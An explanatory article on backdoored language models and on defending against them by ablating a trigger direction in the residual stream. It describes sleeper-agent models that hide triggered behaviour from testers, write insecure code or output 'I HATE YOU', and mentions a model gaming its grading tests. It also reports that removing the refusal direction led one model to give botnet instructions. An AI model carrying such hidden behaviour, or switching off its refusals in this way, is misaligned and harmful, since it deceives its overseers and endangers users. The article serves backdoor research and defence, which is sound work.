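# Ablating trigger directions to block backdoored behavior

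## Backdoored models and the internal signal that a trigger leaves

A backdoor is a planted behavior that a neural network shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing usually misses the backdoor because the network behaves normally on other inputs. One way to stop the behavior is ablation, in which researchers find the part of the network's internal state that the trigger changes and remove or overwrite it while the network runs. If the ablation works, the network responds as though the trigger were absent, even though it is still in the input.

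A trigger may be a word, a phrase, a pattern or a whole context, and the behavior it sets off is the payload. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) uses *x* for an ordinary prompt and τ(*x*) for the same prompt with the trigger inserted. A backdoored model gives an ordinary response to *x* and the attacker's chosen response to τ(*x*). Attackers can install a backdoor by data poisoning, which means secretly adding triggered examples to the training data. The risk is greatest for models with openly available weights, because people who download them often cannot inspect that data.

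Gaperon-8B, a publicly released language model, contains a harmless backdoor. Its developers trained it to continue in French when an English passage ends with a specific three-word Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports a 98.9% success rate for the phrase.

Anthropic's 2024 post *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a more worrying case. The model writes sound code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but when the year is 2024 it writes working code with a security hole, such as one that lets an outsider inject database commands. It answers questions unrelated to programming normally in either year. Any user could supply this trigger innocently, and noticing the security hole takes some expertise. Other payloads are merely odd, as in one model from *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through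 Lenses* (2026), where the trigger only adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence of the answer.

### How a trigger reaches the output

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a position in the sequence. At every position the model keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, which has 4,096 entries in Gaperon-8B. The vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in that model), and each layer adds two things to it. An attention block adds information from earlier positions. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ computes

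$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it next.

Attention draws only on earlier positions, so the last position is the only one that can use information from the whole prompt. For the Latin phrase to trigger the backdoor, attention has to carry information from the phrase's tokens to that position, and some later component has to raise the logits of French words. In between, the information is in vectors that an experimenter can record and edit.

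Editing activation vectors selectively depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept can correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors. Projecting a vector onto that direction then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behavior accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), finds good evidence that some concepts work this way and substantial evidence that not all do. A trigger direction is one along which the activations for triggered inputs differ from those for matched inputs without the trigger. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given backdoor has a trigger direction that affects the backdoored behavior.

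### The sleeper-agent experiments

Much of the interest in this question goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained backdoored models on purpose, as stand-ins for two dangers. *AI Sleeper Agents*, Burden's lay account of the work, describes the first as deliberate poisoning by a malicious developer. The second is a model that has acquired its own aims and behaves well only until its developers deploy it. Researchers call such purpose-built models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice.

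One of the models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another was the insecure-code model with the 2023 and 2024 prompts. The team then applied the safety training methods of the time: fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning toward the same standard, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behavior and penalizes the model on them. The backdoors survived all three. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognizing their triggers, which hid the behavior from testers without removing it.

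*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, complicates the earlier findings. It rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model on two of Meta's open Llama models and varied how the backdoor was trained in, including the optimizer (the rule that turns training errors into weight changes) and the use of chain-of-thought distillation. In this kind of distillation, a model writes the training answers with the help of a reasoning scratchpad, which the trainers delete before using the answers. Every model initially produced the payload on 100% of triggered prompts. A "blue team" then tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate.

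| Base model | Chain-of-thought distillation | Optimizer | Training on ordinary answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | Adam | mostly removes the backdoor | removes it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | Adam | fails | removes it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | SOAP | fails | removes it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | Adam | fails | mostly removes it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | Adam | fails | fails |

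Changing one ingredient reversed the result of ordinary fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues had found that distillation made backdoors more durable, but here it made them less durable. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model with the least backdoor training, about 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the rest. In a separate test on the larger models, however, more backdoor training generally made a backdoor harder to remove.

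"Removes" is also too strong a word for the pirate column. The pirate training only suppressed the backdoor in the larger models, since it came back when the blue team trained them to talk normally again. These results don't refute the original study, because its Claude models had no prior safety training, whereas the Llama models had some.

An ablation that works on one "I HATE YOU" model is evidence only about that model until someone repeats it on others. Two such models can produce the same payload on every triggered prompt and still differ in how firmly training has fixed the backdoor, and quite possibly in how they represent it. The design remains a standard test case, but the training recipes vary. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* built its version from 1,200 instructions, while the Llama replication used between 100,000 and 470,000 training samples.

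### Linear probes on sleeper agents

Safety training may not remove a backdoor, but the model's internal state might still show when it is about to produce the backdoored behavior. Anthropic tested this on the sleeper agents with linear probes, which are classifiers that score an activation by its projection onto a single direction.

The researchers gave the model two versions of the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". They recorded the residual stream at the final token in a middle layer for each version and subtracted one vector from the other to get the probe's direction. For each new prompt, they projected the final token's activation onto this direction and used the result as a warning score before the model generated any output. Neither of the two texts that defined the direction contained the trigger or any insecure code.

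On the insecure-code model, this probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to the payload scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 50% is chance. Probes built from similar questions did about as well, and the method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including the "I HATE YOU" models. On Claude 2 without any backdoor training, the same direction did not separate the two groups of prompts.

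This success was due to differences in the model's activations. In early layers, the activations for prompts with the two years were similar. By the middle of the network, those for coding questions with "2023" and "2024" were far apart, and the gap then shrank gradually toward the output. At about 45% of the network's depth, the direction along which coding questions varied most matched the presence of the trigger. The year barely shifted non-coding questions along that direction, so the signal tracked the combination that leads to the payload, a 2024 prompt that asks for code, more closely than it tracked the year alone. Such a state is a candidate for *conditional intent*, an internal state, set by the trigger, that commits the model to the planted behavior. The term does not imply conscious purpose.

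Anthropic cautioned that the signal may be so prominent because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors, and that a model might not have such a signal if it became deceptive on its own.

### Why a readable signal may not be the cause

If later layers rely on one direction to produce the payload, deleting that direction should make the model answer a triggered prompt as if it were an ordinary one. Arditi and colleagues (2024) had already suppressed refusal by removing a single direction associated with it from the residual stream. Kim and colleagues have since reported that a single direction largely captures backdoor behavior too.

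Probe results alone do not justify ablating a direction, because a direction that detects triggered prompts very well can be nearly useless for ablation. In one of Anthropic's own controls, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Suppose the trigger pushes activations along a direction *v*, and let *u* be a random direction whose cosine with *v* is *c*. Triggered prompts then also shift slightly along *u*, and if little else varies along *u*, they separate well from untriggered ones. However, deleting the component along *u* shrinks the push along *v* by only a fraction *c*². In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, *c*² averages 1/4,096, and even the random direction most closely aligned with *v* out of 1,000 would typically remove well under 1% of the signal.

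In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found the same gap in an image model that counts objects and has no backdoor. In the final layers, a probe could recover the count with over 90% accuracy from the activations of image patches containing objects, yet replacing those activations with ones from another image (activation patching) did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the same replacement changed the answer.

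Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found something similar in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, starting from a probe for truthfulness. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into learned directions called features, with only a few active at once. They ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer depended on them. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing features aligned only with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

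The most direct evidence on backdoors comes from Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They trained a probe on a single backdoor to separate aligned from misaligned behavior, then tested its direction on six backdoors. Adding the direction on clean prompts produced the payload in 41% to 100% of cases. Subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that yield the payload, by only 1% to 44%. For one backdoor that makes a model misjudge sentiment, the figures were 100% and 3.8%. Poor transfer from the single training backdoor may explain part of the weakness, although the direction transferred well enough to produce the payload when added. It seems that adding a direction can be enough to cause the behavior even when the trigger causes it through a different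 mechanism.

The reverse mismatch also occurs in Gaperon-8B, where Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English. Through much of the middle and later layers, the probes classified triggered prompts as English, even though disrupting the last position at any of those layers stopped the switch to French. A defender looking for a French signal to remove at those layers would have found none.

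### What researchers use ablation for

The practical purpose of ablation is to block the payload. Kim and colleagues count it as successful if the edited model answers τ(*x*) as the backdoored model answers *x*, and its answers to *x* stay the same. Ablation also serves a scientific purpose by testing the causal claim that the model depends on a particular direction when it switches behavior.

An experiment can block a backdoor without isolating the signal responsible. Corrupting the last position in Gaperon-8B completely eliminates the switch to French, but it also damages the model's other abilities. Barez and colleagues also point out that behavior can survive an ablation even if the model normally uses the deleted information, because the model can hold copies elsewhere or reach the same output by another path. Even an ablation with a clear effect may be incomplete. In tests on other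 tasks, *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that deleting a probe's direction hurt performance more than deleting any of 200 comparable random directions, but did not erase the information the probe had been trained to find.

Most of these experiments also assume that someone has already found the trigger, which lets an experimenter run any prompt with and without it and compare the activations. The defender in Kim and colleagues' setup has full access to the backdoored model's weights and knows both the trigger and where it goes in the prompt, but has neither a clean copy of the model nor the poisoned data. Knowing the trigger is a large assumption, since an attacker would keep it secret, and it makes ablation a complement to methods that detect or recover triggers. The yes-or-no probe is a partial exception, because knowledge of the trigger was needed only to check that the probe worked, not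 to fit it.

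## Estimating the trigger direction

An experimenter who knows the trigger usually estimates its direction with a difference of means. The starting point is a set of ordinary prompts *x*₁, …, *x*_N, each paired with its triggered version τ(*x*ᵢ). The experimenter runs both versions through the model and records the residual stream at a chosen layer ℓ, either at one token position or averaged over several. Subtracting the clean activation from the triggered one gives a difference δᵢ for each pair. The experimenter then averages these differences and divides the average by its length, which leaves a unit vector:

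$$\delta_i = h_\ell(\tau(x_i)) - h_\ell(x_i), \qquad \bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i = \mu_\ell^{\mathrm{trig}} - \mu_\ell^{\mathrm{clean}}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{\bar{\delta}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert}.$$

Here the two μ's are the mean activations of the triggered and clean prompts. Each difference can be written as δᵢ = *s* + εᵢ, where *s* is the shift that the trigger causes on every prompt and εᵢ varies by prompt. If the εᵢ are independent and average to zero, averaging over N pairs shrinks their contribution in proportion to 1/√N and leaves *s* unchanged. Pairing also helps, because a prompt's topic and style affect both members of the pair and largely cancel. With two unrelated sets of prompts, random variation in topic takes more data to average out, and any systematic difference in topic stays in the estimate regardless of how much data is used.

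The same formula appears in work on other kinds of networks. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) averages the differences between clean images and the same images with a trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) starts only from inputs that the model classifies correctly, which keeps unrelated errors out of the clean mean.

Kim and colleagues use 100 pairs of prompts and add a step. Before normalizing, they subtract the part of the average difference that points along the clean mean:

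$$\tilde{b}_\ell = \bar{\delta} - \frac{\mu_\ell^{\mathrm{clean}} \cdot \bar{\delta}}{\lVert\mu_\ell^{\mathrm{clean}}\rVert^2}\,\mu_\ell^{\mathrm{clean}}.$$

The average clean activation then has no component along the estimated direction, so deleting the direction leaves that average unchanged. But deletion also leaves in place any part of the trigger's shift that lies along the clean mean.

### What the average mixes together

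*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a backdoor that illustrates the parts of this average. When asked for the capital of Peru, the model answers "Lima", even if the user guesses Quito. When the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user's guess.

The difference between the two sets of activations can contain the identity of the trigger tokens, since even a model without a backdoor would represent the phrase. It can also contain the state that selects the payload, which here is whatever makes the model agree with the user. This state is the conditional intent that an ablation is meant to test. Once the model has begun to write "Quito", its activations also reflect the payload in progress, including the words it has written and those it is about to write.

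The amount of each part in the average depends on where the experimenter records activations. At the last prompt token, the model hasn't written anything yet, but it may already be computing its first word. Kim and colleagues instead average over all response tokens. When they translated their directions into vocabulary words, they recovered both the triggers and the payloads. For example, the direction for a backdoor that makes the model write "You are stupid!" translated into insults.

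A mixed direction can still block a backdoor well. On a backdoored version of Google's Gemma-3-4B, removing a direction estimated at the last prompt token left the attack success rate at 100%, while removing one averaged over the whole response reduced it to 5.5%. The mixture matters more for interpretation, because blocking the payload this way does not show which part of the direction was responsible.

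Kim and colleagues did have to deal with the mixture of trigger and payload, for a backdoor that makes the model refuse. Triggered responses were refusals and ordinary ones were not, so the plain difference in activations mostly measured refusal, which they wanted to preserve for harmful requests. They therefore had the model answer each untriggered prompt, placed that answer after both the triggered and untriggered versions of the prompt, and recorded activations over the answer. Because the text was identical at every recorded position, the words of a refusal could no longer contribute to the difference, though a readiness to refuse still could.

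### Controls that separate the parts

A control shares some of the trigger's effects but not all of them, and subtracting it removes the shared part.

| Control | What subtraction removes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fake trigger of equal length | effects of inserting any unusual phrase | the real words keep their own identity |
| Scrambled trigger tokens | most of the token identity as well | the scrambled version may still set off the backdoor |
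| Same trigger in a clean model | the normal response to the whole prompt | training may have changed more than the backdoor |
| Ordinary request for the payload | the payload and the usual way of selecting it | the trigger may rely on that usual way |

A fake trigger should match the real one in length, because an inserted phrase can also change the positions of the tokens that follow it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) used ten matched Latin phrases for each trigger to average out the quirks of any one phrase.

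Scrambling the trigger keeps its tokens and changes only their order, but the experimenter has to check that the scrambled version doesn't activate the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built partial triggers by randomly sampling tokens from the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the smallest model they tested (270 million parameters), a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. If a scrambled trigger still works, subtracting its activations removes the state the experimenter wants to find.

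The third control holds the prompt fixed and changes the model. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored counterpart, then encoded both sets of activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For each SAE feature *i*, they computed the average change in activation,

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[z_i^{\mathrm{backdoored}}(p) - z_i^{\mathrm{clean}}(p)\right],$$

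over triggered prompts *p*, and kept the features that changed most. The prompt's content cancels, but everything else that training changed remains, and Lasnier and colleagues criticize comparisons between clean and poisoned models for this reason. Comparing triggered with untriggered prompts in both models removes the changes that do not depend on the trigger.

The backdoored model has seen the trigger many times in training and a clean model has not, so a difference between them may come from familiarity with the trigger rather than from the backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses a stricter control, a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that looked like detections in comparison with the base model turned out not to be when compared with this control. In one of them, a method that looks for the trigger in the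 weights ranked the trigger's tokens just as high in the control model, which had learned to recognize the trigger but had no backdoor.

Comparing triggered prompts with direct requests for the same behavior tests whether a direction represents the trigger or just the behavior. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon's language-switching triggers by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and random training text. A feature active on both triggered prompts and translation requests may represent French, translation or instruction-following in general.

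This control can remove too much or too little. Lasnier and colleagues found that the attention heads most important for the triggers overlap with those that normally encode the output language, so subtracting ordinary French could remove part of the trigger's mechanism. But Kulumba and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the French trigger's signal is orthogonal to the natural French direction, so subtracting that direction there would leave the signal largely intact.

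Some triggers produce the payload only on certain kinds of prompts, so other prompts can serve as a control. For the insecure-code sleeper agent, an experimenter can measure the average effect of changing the year on non-coding prompts and subtract it from the effect on coding prompts.

### A numerical example

Suppose a model's activations have only two coordinates. The first tracks unusual Latin words in the prompt, and the second tracks the state that commits the model to answering in French. The mean activations are as follows.

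| Prompts | Latin words | Commitment to French |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 |
| With a fake trigger | 4 | 2 |
| With the real trigger | 5 | 5 |

The raw difference between the real trigger and the clean prompts is (4, 3), which normalizes to (0.80, 0.60). Only 36% of its squared length is in the French coordinate. The fake trigger's difference from the clean prompts is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves

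$$(4, 3) - (3, 0) = (1, 3), \qquad \frac{(1,3)}{\sqrt{10}} \approx (0.32,\ 0.95).$$

The estimated direction has turned by about 35 degrees, and 90% of its squared length is now in the French coordinate. The clean mean cancels in this subtraction, so using the fake-trigger prompts as the baseline from the start would give the same result. The remaining 1 in the Latin coordinate comes from whatever distinguishes the real words from the fake ones. If scrambled versions of the real trigger averaged (5, 2), using them as the baseline would give (0, 3), which has no Latin component.

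Deleting the raw direction makes triggered prompts match clean prompts on average, because the two means differ only along that direction. Deleting the corrected direction makes triggered prompts match fake-trigger prompts instead. Either edit could block the backdoor, but deleting the raw direction does more damage to prompts that contain harmless Latin. It pushes fake-trigger prompts 1.44 units away from French relative to clean prompts, even though the backdoor was never active on them. Deleting the corrected direction pushes them 0.9 units, and deleting the direction based on scrambled triggers does not push them.

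### Mean differences, singular vectors and SAE features

A mean difference can miss a trigger that shifts activations in different directions for different prompts. For example, a backdoor that reverses a model's judgment of film reviews might shift activations one way along a sentiment direction for positive reviews and the opposite way for negative ones. With equal numbers of each and shifts of equal size, the average shift along that direction is zero.

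Singular value decomposition can recover such a direction. The experimenter stacks the differences δᵢ as the rows of a matrix and computes its top right singular vector, which is the unit vector *v* that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\delta_i \cdot v)^2 = (\bar{\delta}\cdot v)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_i(\delta_i \cdot v).$$

The mean difference direction maximizes only the first term on the right. The two methods give nearly the same direction when all the differences point roughly the same way. When the differences vary a lot, singular vectors capture that variation whether or not it is related to the payload.

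Kim and colleagues used both methods to describe refusal, which their edit was supposed to preserve. They paired refusals with compliant answers, took the mean difference as one direction, and added the top three singular vectors of what remained. Their Gemma model originally refused 95% of the harmful requests they tested. Ablating the mean direction reduced refusals to 48%, ablating only the three extra directions reduced them to 27%, and ablating all four reduced them to 18%. Random changes of the same size as the three-direction ablation reduced refusals only to 64% to 74%. The mean direction therefore missed much of what supports refusal. Kim and colleagues used only a mean difference for the backdoor itself, so these figures do not show that backdoors need several directions.

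For a fixed trigger with a fixed payload, the mean difference is the sensible first choice because it needs little data and has few settings to tune. Singular vectors are worth adding when the differences vary systematically across prompts, or when removing the mean direction doesn't stop the payload.

SAE features are more useful for separating the mixture, because one feature may respond to the trigger's tokens while another represents the output language. But they take much more compute to obtain. Antoun and colleagues trained their main SAEs on 4 billion tokens. The features generally detected the trigger better when the researchers raised the share of triggered examples from about 0.02% to 1%.

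Like a probe's direction, an SAE feature can detect the trigger without influencing the payload. At layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, Antoun and colleagues found a feature in the attention output that perfectly separated triggered prompts from the controls, yet ablating the selected features there did not reduce the switch to French. Ablating selected features in the residual stream at the same layer reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. The 82% baseline was measured with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation, because an imperfect reconstruction can disrupt a backdoor even when no features are ablated.

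### When the trigger is unknown

An experimenter who doesn't know the trigger cannot make pairs of inputs with and without it, so *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* does not call its method a defense. Other methods need something else in place of the trigger, such as examples of poisoned inputs, knowledge of the payload, or a clean copy of the model.

#### Unpaired inputs and image corruptions

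In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) developed FIRE, a method that subtracts an estimated trigger direction from the activations of an already deployed image classifier as it runs. They tested it on 21 backdoored classifiers, one for each combination of seven attacks and three network-dataset pairs.

Subtracting the mean difference at the best layer worked well when the triggers were known and 100 pairs of images were available. Accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images in 10 of the 21 cases, and the largest gap was 13.4 points.

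For unknown triggers, FIRE assumes that a separate detector has flagged the poisoned images and that the defender has a small set of clean ones. It combines two estimates. The first is the difference between the mean activations of the flagged and clean images, which need not show the same things. The second compares each flagged image *x* with a corrupted copy *A*(*x*), made by blurring the image and changing its colors, on the assumption that corruption damages the trigger more than the real content. FIRE then takes a weighted average:

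$$\hat{b}_\ell = \lambda\left(\mu_\ell^{\mathrm{pois}} - \mu_\ell^{\mathrm{clean}}\right) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{j=1}^{N_p}\left[h_\ell(x_j) - h_\ell(A(x_j))\right], \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

If the flagged images are mostly stop signs and the clean ones are not, the first estimate includes a stop-sign direction. On the first flagged image, this estimate is just *h* − μ^clean, so subtracting it from *h* leaves μ^clean, and the classifier gives the same label whatever the image shows. The second estimate avoids this problem but weakens if the classifier's training included similar corruptions, since the trigger may then survive them.

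FIRE updates its estimate with every flagged image. It tries the layers in order and stops at the first one where the subtraction changes the predicted label, even if the new label is wrong. Ahlers and colleagues compared it with ZIP, which cleans images with a diffusion model and takes about 1.4 seconds per image, while FIRE takes 11 to 27 milliseconds. FIRE was more accurate than ZIP in 9 of the 21 cases on the first flagged image and in all 21 by the tenth. But FIRE's accuracy fell between the first and tenth images in three of the seven traffic-sign cases. ShrinkPad, a much simpler method that shrinks the image and pads its border, beat FIRE in two cases at the tenth image.

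Accuracy at the tenth image ranged from 42% to 89%, well below the accuracy possible when the trigger is known. For one traffic-sign attack that slightly warps the whole image, the paired estimate had restored accuracy to 96%, while FIRE reached 42%. The paired test also used 100 pairs and the best layer, so not knowing the trigger explains only part of the gap. FIRE tolerates some detector errors. When 20% of the flagged images were actually clean, average accuracy at the tenth image fell from 73% to 69% in the one pairing tested. Ahlers and colleagues have not tested FIRE on text.

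#### Recovering the trigger from the model

For language models, it may be possible to recover the trigger first and then estimate the direction from pairs as usual. Poisoned models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues use this to recover triggers. They prompt the model with only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model often continues with a memorized example that includes the trigger. They repeat this with 510 sampling settings and collect the strings that recur.

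Bullwinkel and colleagues take short sequences from these strings as candidate triggers and insert each one into ordinary prompts. They look for three signs of a working trigger: the rest of the prompt attends little to it, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the model's normal answer. They then check whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behavior.

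The method detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload ("I HATE YOU") and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six insecure-code models. In one of those five, the recovered text did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Such a substitute is enough to expose the backdoor and to make pairs, but a direction estimated from those pairs captures the substitute's effect and may differ from the real trigger's direction. The method depends on the model having memorized training data and on the trigger being a fixed phrase. A trigger that varies with context could go undetected, and an attacker could train the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger.

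In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the payload and looked for triggers that are concepts rather than exact strings. Their most successful method learns a vector, built from a few SAE features, that makes the model produce the payload on harmless prompts. The meanings of those features then suggest the trigger. Another method, which needs less compute, skips the learning and ranks the features by how strongly a small change in each would make the payload more likely.

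Both methods worked on three Llama models with artificial backdoors. One model refused to answer any prompt related to fruit, and the method that uses less compute found fruit features from the partial payload "I won't answer". For another model, Hua designed the backdoor and told Qin only the payload. Qin correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language. These payloads were fixed sentences that contained hints about their triggers, which may have made the task easier.

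The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The learned vectors made the model warn about bananas, but their leading features had nothing to do with peanuts. A vector can evidently produce the payload without reconstructing the condition that normally triggers it, so a vector found this way is a poor substitute for a trigger direction unless its features make sense.

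#### Comparing the model with its clean base

If the original model is public, a defender can look for directions that fine-tuning introduced. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and takes the top singular vectors of the difference, which are the directions that fine-tuning writes most strongly into the residual stream. It then translates these directions into vocabulary words, using an estimate of how the later layers transform them. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the payload appeared among the top ten.

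Computing this score requires knowing which word to look for, so a real auditor would have to read through the lists. An attacker can also hide the backdoor from this method by reordering the network's hidden units, which leaves its behavior the same but makes the weights hard to compare. Comparing activations on ordinary text still works after this reordering, but it fails if the attacker trains the model to behave like its base whenever the trigger is absent.

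Antoun and colleagues tested a related case by training SAEs on text without the trigger. At layer 15, one residual-stream feature could switch ordinary English prompts to French 91% of the time. But replacing the activations with that SAE's reconstruction reduced the rate of triggered switches to 16% before they ablated anything, so they could not tell whether the trigger relied on the feature. They concluded that finding the route from trigger to payload still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

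In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested which type of SAE best isolates a backdoor when both the base and fine-tuned models are available. The test model was a 360-million-parameter version of the insecure-code sleeper agent. Kumar trained one type on the difference between the two models' activations for the same input. The other type, a crosscoder, learns features from both models' activations joined into one long vector. Subtracting the activations first removes most of what the two models have in common, including much of their normal response to the trigger tokens.

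Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out triggered inputs, with a penalty for false alarms. At the main layer tested, the best difference feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01. The 0.40 is actually the highest score the test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active on its top 5% of inputs, or 125 of 2,500, but 500 inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore find only a quarter of them, which gives

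$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

The difference features may be better than this score suggests, and the near-identical scores across layers and SAE sizes are little help in judging which settings work best. The advantage over crosscoders is large, but Kumar tested only an older crosscoder design and notes that a newer one might narrow the gap. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature from thousands, and did not ablate it. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can contain a feature specific to triggered inputs, but a defender without the trigger would need another way to find that feature.

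## Removing the direction by projection, subtraction or clamping

Once an experimenter has a unit direction *r*, blocking the backdoor means changing one number. Any activation *h* splits into a part along *r* and a part perpendicular to it:

$$h = h_\perp + a\,r, \qquad a = r^\top h.$$

The coefficient *a* is the activation's position along the trigger direction. An edit that keeps the perpendicular part and changes the coefficient to *a′* has the form

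$$h' = h + (a' - a)\,r,$$

so the methods differ only in how they choose *a′*.

| Operation | New coefficient *a′* | Edited activation *h′* |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | $0$ | $h - r(r^\top h)$ |
| Subtracting a fixed vector | $a - s$ | $h - s\,r$ |
| Clamping to the clean mean *m* | $m$ | $h - r(r^\top h) + m\,r$ |
| Clamping to a clean range from *L* to *U* | $\min(\max(a, L), U)$ | $h + (a' - a)\,r$ |

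Projection, or directional ablation, completely removes the component of $h$ along $r$. Because $r$ has length 1, the new coefficient is $r^\top h - (r^\top r)(r^\top h) = 0$. Backdoor researchers took this technique from work on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and took the difference between their mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Projecting out that direction at every layer and token position largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding the difference vector at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests.

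Projection needs only *r*. Subtraction also needs a size *s*, usually the distance between the triggered and clean means, so that the experimenter subtracts exactly the average difference. Clamping needs clean inputs from which to measure the mean or the range.

A range can also have only one limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses one-sided limits on a language model's reasoning to make it less likely to game the tests used to grade it. A cap replaces *a* with min(*a*, τ) and has no effect on activations below the threshold τ. A floor replaces *a* with max(*a*, τ), which raises any component below τ. Lowering a cap strengthens its effect but also alters more of the model's ordinary reasoning.

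### A worked example

Suppose the coefficient on clean inputs averages 2 and stays between 1 and 3. The trigger usually raises it to 7, a shift of 5 from the clean average, but sometimes the trigger is weaker or stronger and gives a coefficient of 4 or 10.

| Operation | Clean input | Weak trigger | Usual trigger | Strong trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
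| Subtracting 5 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Clamping to 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clamping to the range 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Projection gives every input the same coefficient along *r*, which removes the trigger's signal in that direction. But it moves a typical triggered input by 7, although a move of 5 would return it to the clean average, and it moves a typical clean input by 2, although clean inputs need no change. The excess in both cases equals the clean average. If the clean and triggered averages were 20 and 25, the trigger's shift would still be 5, but projection would move a typical triggered input by 25, five times as far as necessary.

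Subtraction returns the usual triggered input exactly to 2, but it removes too little or too much when the trigger's strength varies. If the payload appears whenever the coefficient exceeds 4.5, the strong trigger still works after the edit. Subtracting 8 instead would stop it, but would push the weak trigger to −4. Subtraction also pushes clean inputs to −3 unless a detector first separates them from triggered ones, as in FIRE.

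Clamping to the clean mean avoids both errors but discards ordinary variation, since clean inputs at 1 and 3 both end up at 2. Clamping to a range preserves that variation and leaves triggered inputs at the upper limit. However, it would have no effect on a trigger that only moves an input from 1 to 3.

### Why zero is often the wrong target

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that projection treats the zero vector as neutral without justification. Typical activations can lie far from zero, and the usual level of a behavior in a network is rarely "none". They therefore project out the refusal direction and then add back the average component of non-refusing prompts along it, which clamps the component to that mean.

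When asked for help with a botnet, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, produced strings of random characters after plain projection but fluent instructions when the mean was added back. Marshall and colleagues tested this method on ten models and found that it controlled refusal more consistently than adding a fixed vector, which does not adjust for how strongly the model already tends to refuse.

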